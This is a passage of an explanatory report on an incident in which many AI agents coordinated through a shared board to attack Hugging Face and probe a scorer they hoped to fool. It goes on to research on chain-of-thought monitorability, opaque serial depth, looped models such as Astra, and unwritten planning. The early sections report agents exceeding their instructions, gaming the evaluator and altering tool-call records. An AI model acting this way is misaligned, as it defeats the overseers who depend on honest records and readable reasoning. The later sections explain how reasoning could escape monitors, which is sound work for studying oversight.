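Agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, with words such as "hold", "veto" and "owner". One team's shared storage held a file that only one member, B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared while B was not responding. Another member, D, had a copy and considered in its reasoning whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that a teammate in a similar position had waited for a set time and then acted. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

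The rules did not always work this well. One agent announced a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, too little time for anyone to reply. Another discovered that someone had ignored its "hold" and changed a shared file, so the job it was about to start would have run the wrong thing. But a veto could change a plan. One agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

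#### Experiments at one agent's expense

The board let agents test actions whose results an agent working alone would have had to predict. Some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that performed them, so they were useful only because other agents could learn from the results.

Early on 9 July, one agent reported that its working environment had unexpectedly restarted. Others tried to find out how to cause a restart on purpose, because it might load their easier version of the target. One agent urged another to try a method that might crash it permanently. The agent that volunteered said it would report back, but it never did. Over the next ten minutes, the others posted increasingly firm warnings against repeating the test.

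Their next theory was that restarts happened when an environment ran out of memory. The theory lost support when agents that had been using almost no memory reported restarts too. Another agent confidently forecast when the next wave of restarts would come, and was wrong. Eventually an agent built a logging system to distinguish between the remaining explanations. Over a few days, agents had used the board to propose explanations, compare them with results and discard some, and the results often came from agents that hadn't proposed the explanations.

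Agents sometimes wrote out the pros and cons of taking part. One had prepared an experiment on the scorer, to run when it submitted its own answer. Shortly before submitting, it reasoned that it was more than 90 per cent sure of its existing answer, that the experiment could help it in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and that the risk of spoiling its task was perhaps more than 20 per cent. It removed the experiment. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to end its run for a test, and the others pressed it to do so. It believed that the scorer would reject its answer anyway, and concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not determine the result of that test.

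They believe the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also say it is hard to know how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

#### Why agents joined the attack

The agents' written reasons for joining the attack were often vague. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and allowed several motives per joining agent. The researchers did not check the classifications closely.

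| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues say the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer. The table partly supports both accounts, since nearly every agent mentioned both aims. Wijk and colleagues base their ranking of the motives partly on a further classification, in which about 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other attempts. They add that the two motives were often hard to separate.

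Many agents had no clear account of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, but hoped to find something interesting and share it. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators, reasoned that earlier agents' logs might contain some new approach even if all their attempts had failed. Others took on part of the work without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. Many recognized that the attack was outside their instructions, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

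Such passages contain very little comparison of outcomes. The attack as a whole involved a lot of planning, but an investigator who sampled a few of the 700 transcripts might have found agents mostly going along with what other agents were doing.

### How much of the plan investigators could recover

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the chains of thought and were often millions of tokens long. Most entries were fragments of files, because the agents had to split anything long into pieces. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but ran or inspected far fewer.

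To check how complete the record was, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely agent behind another six. They estimate from this that the record covers a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

On earlier visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They could read the name "PHASEONE" in these transcripts but thought it referred to a stage in some large project. They learned only from the fuller set that PHASEONE was an agent, and that it had been directing much of the work.

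Some of the meaning may never have been in the text. PHASEONE10841's first message was a few words long, saying little more than that its flaw led nowhere and it wanted ideas, yet other agents seemed to understand messages like this immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared a background because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, an agent could leave out a good deal of information that the reading agent already had in its weights.

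Parts of the record were missing or wrong. A restart returned an agent to an earlier state and erased recent activity from its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote about finding messages from itself that it did not remember sending. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. The estimates were usually accurate to within a minute, but one was off by about nine hours.

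At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that agents had altered, so the record did not match what had run. Wijk and colleagues found only alterations that were small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. They did not find agents manipulating their chains of thought to fool the scorer.

The three investigators could not read this much text in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

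Readers of the published report see even less of the chains of thought. OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts, so it paraphrases many of the others. In some paraphrases, Wijk and colleagues mark a phrase whose meaning they were unsure of even after reading the original.

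## Why long plans have to pass through text, and which designs weaken this

Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If a plan is long enough, these models have to work through it in writing.

### Why information cannot flow back down

A transformer is a stack of layers. The latest token enters at the bottom as a list of numbers, each layer changes the numbers in turn, and the top layer's output determines the next token. Each layer can also read numbers that the network stored while processing earlier tokens. Layer 20 can read what the network had computed for those tokens by the time it reached layer 20, but nothing from the layers above. Every token goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is.

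Information can therefore move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, but not down. Suppose a network with 100 layers computes a result at layer 90. Later passes can read the stored result from layer 91 onwards, which leaves ten layers to work with. To make the result available from layer 1, the model has to write a token that conveys it, because a written token enters the next pass at layer 1.

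In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the externalized reasoning property, which combines two claims. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the network's design. The second depends on training, since models that learned from human text tend to use words the way people do.

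*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) supports the first claim mathematically by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC0, which are problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. With T written steps, a transformer whose width grows slightly with input length can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can.

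In experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, especially for networks with few layers. One task was iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed divisor. Starting with 3 and dividing by 97 gives 3, 9, 81, 62, 61 and so on. Each number depends on the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut for large, suitably chosen divisors.

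The number of written steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input's length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between 10 written steps and 1,000. These theorems describe what happens as inputs keep getting longer, so they don't show where a particular model runs out of steps.

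### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose measuring a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a token in its chain of thought. They connect this measure to planning because complexity theorists widely believe that shallow circuits cannot solve a standard planning problem, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. If they are right, a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

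To define a network's depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit of small operations, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. The network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function without being vastly larger than the network. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow version of any network. Counting layers would be simpler, but people can disagree about what counts as a layer, and some kinds of layer involve more steps in sequence than others.

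They then mark the interpretable points and measure the longest path between them. In an ordinary language model, every token is such a point, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For example, an artificial neuron with four inputs multiplies them all by their weights at once (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and transforms the sum (one step), so its depth is four. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes only ten steps, so a network can become much wider without becoming much deeper.

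By hand, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The bound for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, the context adds only 120 to the bound. A long document therefore adds much more computation but very few sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds, though its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than the ones they worked out by hand.

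Most of these steps are additions and other small operations, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. The table below leaves out smaller factors and applies the formulas to an invented model with 100 layers (L) that produces 10,000 tokens or hidden steps (T).

| Design | Longest opaque chain, in layers | Example |
|---|---|---|
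| Transformer that reasons in text | L | 100 |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden values from each token to the next | L + T | 10,100 |
| Model that reasons in vectors instead of tokens | L × T | 1,000,000 |
| Model with a lasting memory of stored activations | No limit set by L or T | – |

The argument depends on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a step alone, or whether training pushed that step to resemble human writing.

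Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set a more specific rule in work done at Redwood Research. Their version, NLS depth, counts a token as a break in the opaque chain only if it meets these conditions:

- The token got its meaning from training on material that people can understand, which includes code and images.
- Developers have not expanded the model's outputs beyond such tokens, for instance by adding invented symbols for it to reason with.
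- Developers have not modified the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

The last condition is needed because a developer could translate a network's activations into long blocks of text and back again at every step. The system would appear to reason in words, but the words might only encode the activations.

For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

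with the logarithms rounded up. Here d is the width of the network and S is the length of the context. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count gives 1,954. This is less than half of the 4,490 in the DeepMind table because Sheffield and colleagues count any operation on two numbers as one step, which lets them merge several small operations. Depths from the two methods should not be compared with each other.

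None of the open reasoning models that Sheffield and colleagues examined had an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. If training budgets keep growing at their historical rate, the researchers expect depth to rise by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years.

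Depth can be a misleading measure. For example, 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from repeatedly rescaling tables of 16 numbers. This calculation uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition.

NLS depth also applies to agent scaffolds, where text summaries, memory files and written messages don't increase it, because they break the opaque chain. If the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on models of ordinary design, all 1,200 together had the same NLS depth as a single agent. They still produced more text than three investigators could read.

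### Ten passes for a thousand steps

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer performs one useful step, and a plan takes 1,000 steps in sequence. The model needs at least 1,000 / 100 = 10 forward passes, and each pass ends with a written token. A hypothetical example on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses the same figures. In it, a model with an evil plot would have to write down about a tenth of the plot after each pass, and a monitor could catch it in the text.

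The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. Ten tokens might be seven or eight words. The database agent could compare its three methods in its activations and write only "use backup and replay", which would pass on the decision without revealing any of the predicted downtimes. Gemma 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 262,000, so ten tokens can carry at most 180 bits. Later passes can also read much of what earlier passes stored, but only from the corresponding layer upwards, so the tokens need to carry only what the lower layers will use.

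On the other hand, ten is a minimum that assumes every layer does a useful step of planning. Real networks probably fall short of that, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

The limit also applies only to steps that must happen in sequence. If a network has already scored 1,024 options, it can find the best in ten rounds of comparing pairs. It could also predict the results of many actions at once, if it had learned enough about similar actions. Predicting a single course of events is harder to do in parallel, because each prediction depends on the one before. Sheffield and colleagues accept that a system can consider many strategies in parallel, but expect developing and revising a particular one to take many sequential steps.

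People disagree about how low the limit has to be. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model should count as reasoning mainly in text if it can do no more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words. By his count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 of these operations, so his limit would allow 250 passes in a row without words. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, quotes Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute against such generous limits. Irving called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound" and said the experts on circuits he had asked so far agreed that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low.

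The arithmetic also does not guarantee that the tokens are readable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could give its tokens meanings that nobody can decode, and warn that a chain of thought might contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations. NLS depth does not detect either problem. It stays the same even if ordinary training makes a model's text impossible to understand. Sheffield and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted a measure that developers could calculate before training a model.

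### Running the same layers again

One way to get more steps from a network is to use some of its layers more than once before each token. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and a network built this way is a looped transformer. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network with four layers that runs the middle two three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The network runs to a depth of eight, although it stores the weights of only four layers, and then writes a token like any other transformer. Its opaque serial depth is the same as that of an eight-layer network.

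Repeating a layer usually helps a model less than adding a new one, because repetition reuses the same weights and adds no capacity to store knowledge. But according to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory.

Models that reason wholly in vectors also remove the written token. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the numbers at the top of the network back into the bottom, as if they were the next token. If the four-layer network ran ten times this way, it would carry out 40 layers of processing without writing anything. The looped version would carry out 80 layers over ten tokens, but never more than eight between one token and the next. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 1,000 steps of reasoning in COCONUT would make the computation 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

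Models that reason in vectors are hard to train. Human writing contains many examples of people reasoning in words, which a model can learn from, but no examples of reasoning in vectors. Astral Codex Ten gives this as the reason developers can't yet let a model loop until it finishes a problem.

A system can produce text without its long computations passing through that text. In a 2026 design called the full-bandwidth transformer, the model writes tokens and also passes vectors from one step to the next. A monitor could read every word and still miss much of the reasoning, because it passed through the vectors. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues measure the longest opaque path even if the system produces text along the way.

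Looped transformers can also create such a path through the numbers they store for later tokens. In the ordinary version, each repetition of a layer reads only what earlier tokens stored at the same repetition. To save memory, a developer might keep only the values from the last repetition for every repetition to read. Layer 2's first run on a new token could then use values from its third run on the previous token. Each token would add several layers to the opaque chain, and over 1,000 tokens the four-layer network's chain could be thousands of layers long. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another LessWrong post, argues that limiting the number of loops per token may not limit opaque serial depth in such a model. Sheffield and colleagues agree that this sharing would greatly increase NLS depth.

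### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Before OpenAI responded, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that reusing layers, as looped transformers do, does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. It may let a model write fewer tokens, but so does making the model larger. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, is therefore wrong to describe looped transformers in general as producing no readable text except the final answer, though that description fits models that reason wholly in vectors.

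Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

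If his statement is accurate and refers to the whole opaque chain, it rules out the most extreme possibilities. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so the comparison doesn't give a number for Astra. Astral Codex Ten uses guesses of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra as an illustration. If GPT-4 did have 120 layers, a factor of two would allow Astra up to 240. At one step per layer, a 1,000-step plan would then need at least five passes, compared with nine at 120 layers.

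GPT-4 may also be the wrong model to compare with. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At 22 per cent growth a year, depth would normally take about five and a half years to triple.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked three questions:

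1. Could OpenAI run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and get much better performance?
2. Is Astra's ability to reason without text a large jump, or above the earlier trend?
3. Does the design make it natural to increase depth massively in a future model?

The main reason to treat loops differently from ordinary layers is that developers can increase the number of loops after training. A developer can't add layers to a finished transformer and expect it to work better, but the experimental looped model Huginn, trained with 32 loops on average, could make use of 64. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary one of the same maximum depth, but that developers are more likely to make a looped model extremely deep.

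Several people, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, worried that OpenAI had started a race towards more recurrence. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

The published research gives mixed evidence about such a race. The LessWrong post includes a summary of it by Claude Fable, an AI model, though the post's author had not read most of the papers. According to the summary, Huginn's average of 32 loops is still the highest for any model with at least its 3.5 billion parameters. Later models used fewer, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, used two. If this pattern holds for frontier models, developers would have little reason to use hundreds of loops. No public experiment has tested that, and the post's figure of three or four loops for Astra is a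 guess.

Outsiders have since tested Astra on tasks that allow no written reasoning, which bears on Greenblatt's second question. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is considerably harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, though greater depth may have contributed.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many loops Astra uses, whether it can run with more, or how its loops share stored values. It also hasn't said whether Pachocki's figure is the depth for one token or for everything the model generates. These two depths are nearly the same with ordinary storage, but could differ by a factor of thousands with shared values. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture.

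Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the paper "Chain of Thought Monitorability", were working at OpenAI by then and publicly made statements similar to Pachocki's. OpenAI dismissed both around the start of October, along with Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote the paper. Understanding AI reports that the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable, and that they believe this was connected to their dismissal. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

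### Proposals to disclose serial depth

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to publish monitorability results and to weigh them when considering a new architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the first reports about Astra, recommends that AI companies report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would do this even for internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product around it.

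Companies could protect their designs by reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. Outside evaluators would verify the figure without needing to see the architecture. Interviews with employees might be enough, if employees could also report false statements to the evaluators. Redwood Research also asks companies to share their evidence on monitorability and publish a policy on how they trade off monitorability against performance.

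Reporting the depth at which a company currently runs its models would not settle the worry about a dial. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that it could also help to know the greatest depth at which a model can readily run and still perform well. Greenblatt asked a similar question about Astra.

Depth also doesn't fully measure how much information agents can exchange without text. If one agent could read part of another's stored activations, the two might share a great deal while only slightly lengthening the longest opaque chain. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to say separately whether their agents communicate or share memories as vectors.

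## How much planning models do without writing it down

A network's serial depth limits what it can compute between words, but doesn't show whether it uses that capacity to plan. To find out, some researchers look inside networks for a representation of a plan, then alter it to see whether the behaviour changes. Others give models multi-step problems and don't let them write anything before the answer.

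### A small network that plans

The clearest example of unwritten planning is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, trained the network by reinforcement learning without giving it the rules or a search procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that it has only 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model.

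In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the network's activations that predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. The network also tended to walk in circles at the start of a level. Training had encouraged this behavior, which gave the network more time to compute before committing to a push.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network makes its plans. Its memory consists of 96 grids, each laid out like the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high value in one square of a "down" grid, for example, means that a box in that square will go down. The network plans roughly as follows:

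1. It marks short pieces of path that lead away from the boxes and towards the targets.
2. It extends these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers straight lines and turns when it can't continue.
3. If a path hits a wall, a negative value appears at that end and spreads back along the path. This erases the last few steps, so a different route can emerge.
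4. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

The second step uses a simple world model, because the connections that extend a path encode where each push would move a box. The fourth step chooses between predicted routes.

To check that the network uses these grids, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 grids had stored from earlier moves. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37 grids. Editing the grids for box and player movements made the network choose a different move in 88.1 per cent of attempts. Although the network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, it solved a 40 × 40 level after they strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4.

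Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real mesa-optimizer, with an objective slightly different from the one it trained on. Training slightly penalized every step, but the plan grids don't record path length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because shorter routes tend to connect first, and the researchers got it to take the longer of two routes.

Their account is incomplete, since they could not interpret 21 of the grids, but it is strong evidence that a network's weights can contain a planner. But this network had two advantages over a language model. It was trained on a single kind of puzzle, and its design passes hidden values from one move to the next, so it could continue an unfinished plan without writing anything down.

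### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of unwritten planning in a language model comes from poetry. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model's features, which are patterns in its activations that correspond to concepts, and found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

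When the researchers suppressed these features, the model prepared for a different rhyme, "habit", and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a line about moonlight, for instance, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes this evidence as a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Researchers have since looked for the same kind of evidence in open models, with weaker results.

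Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, began by tightening the definition. Earlier studies had often used a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a model's later words from its current activations, and treated successful predictions as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the later output of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

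- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea later.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would probably write "is" first even without representing "Austin", so the example shows no backward planning. The definition doesn't require a model to compare outcomes, so a model can meet it without planning in the sense the planning premise uses.

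Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model must anticipate a word like "accountant". All five models wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar test with numbers, some models could work out the answer but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

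In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that favoured "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made the model less likely to use "an" correctly, and multiplying them by five greatly improved performance where models had failed. This also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have had an early form of the same mechanism.

The same models showed much less planning when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen tested them on 985 opening lines, and the largest model found a proper rhyme for about 60 per cent of them. They then replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning, but the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The models mostly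 wrote the second line without preparing for its ending and retrieved the rhyming sound only near the end.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether models use the information that probes find. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, most clearly in the larger models. Ma and Rui then ran each model on pairs of lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear".

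This worked in 67 per cent of attempts for Gemma-3-27B, but in no more than 7 per cent for any of the other 13 models. Copying the activations at the last word worked about three quarters of the time in the largest Qwen and Llama models, so these models were getting the rhyme from that word and not using the information at the line break. Probes alone would have missed this difference. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, so their percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is large.

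*What's the plan?* gives an example that bears more directly on written reasoning. When researchers nudge a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes a chain of thought that justifies that answer. The conclusion can therefore shape the reasoning from the start, even though it appears last. This takes very little unwritten planning, because the model only has to keep track of one answer.

### Finding a path without notes

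Planning a rhyme takes only one or two steps, looking up a sound and aiming for it, so it doesn't show how many steps a model can plan. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a task in which they could set the exact number of steps.

Each problem is a star-shaped graph, with several branches of equal length leading out from a central node. Suppose the centre connects to A, B and C. A leads to D and then G, B leads to E and then H, and C leads to F and then I. The model receives a list of these connections and a target, say H, and has to name the first node on the path from the centre to H. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace H back to E and E back to B. Longer branches require more steps of the same kind.

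Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and rewarded only the final answer, so a model got no more credit for tracing part of a branch than for guessing. They increased the length until the models did no better than chance.

| How the model got its method | Model | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training on final answers | Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 3 |
| Training on final answers | Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 |
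| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 7 |
| Training on shorter paths, then a test on longer ones | Best of the trained language models | 8 |
| Training on a mixture of short and long paths (earlier research) | Small transformers | At least 15 |
| Training to write out each step | Xu and colleagues' control test | 20, the most they tried |

Models that trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet some that trained on shorter paths could handle eight. The models could carry out the longer computation but could not discover it from final answers alone. Their mistakes also suggest that they had learned the right method. In 95 per cent of its errors, Qwen 2.5-7B, one of the smaller language models, named a node on the correct branch, so it had traced the path but stopped too soon.

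Once models could write down the steps, they learned to solve 20-step problems in only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues conclude that, if the same limits apply more broadly, models may have to write out complex reasoning. That would make the reasoning easier to monitor.

But developers do not normally train a model on problems of just one length. Ordinary training data contain easy and hard versions of many skills, which is closer to the mixture that let small transformers reach at least 15 steps. Xu and colleagues excluded that mixture because they wanted to know what models could discover without help. They acknowledge that real tasks may offer hints along the way that a star graph does not. Their results are therefore better evidence about how hard unwritten planning is to discover than about how much of it a frontier model has learned.

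### The no-CoT time horizon

To compare models across many kinds of task, researchers estimate a no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, measured it with a large collection of benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, later work by the same team, describes tests of Astra.

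The team used 31 public benchmarks that call for a very short answer and six that call for a longer output, such as a program. They cover maths, science, puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage, among other things. Each problem comes with an estimate of how long it would take a person. The model has to answer immediately, and the researchers fit a curve to its results, which amounts to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

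Here t is the time a person would need for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. The calculation gives every benchmark equal weight and corrects for lucky guesses.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon was 3.0 minutes, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Astra was harder to measure because it scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks. So few problems were too hard for it that the curve was almost flat, and its horizon on the 31 short-answer benchmarks was 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

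The researchers dealt with this by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes. They believe the true figure is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

The estimate depends heavily on imaginary tasks that the researchers assumed Astra would always fail. When they varied the number and length of these tasks, the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. A reader asked what evidence justified assuming total failure. One of the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail at very long tasks too. The researchers also tried leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered. This gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra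 does best.

The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, using only maths problems. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the institute warned that contamination may have inflated this figure. Astra may have seen some of the problems during training and remembered the answers. The two estimates have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is some evidence that they are about right, but neither is precise.

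The tests suggest that Astra's ability to reason without text is above the earlier trend, a possibility Greenblatt had raised. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may have reached 30 minutes years early. The tests don't show how much of the increase came from recurrent depth, other changes in training, or greater general ability.

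A horizon of 19 minutes does not mean that Astra can reliably do 19-minute tasks in its head. On the researchers' fitted curve, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 1.5 minutes, and about 26 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks. Results also vary a great deal from one kind of task to another:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon |
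|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% | 24 min |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 min |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 min |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 min |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 sec |
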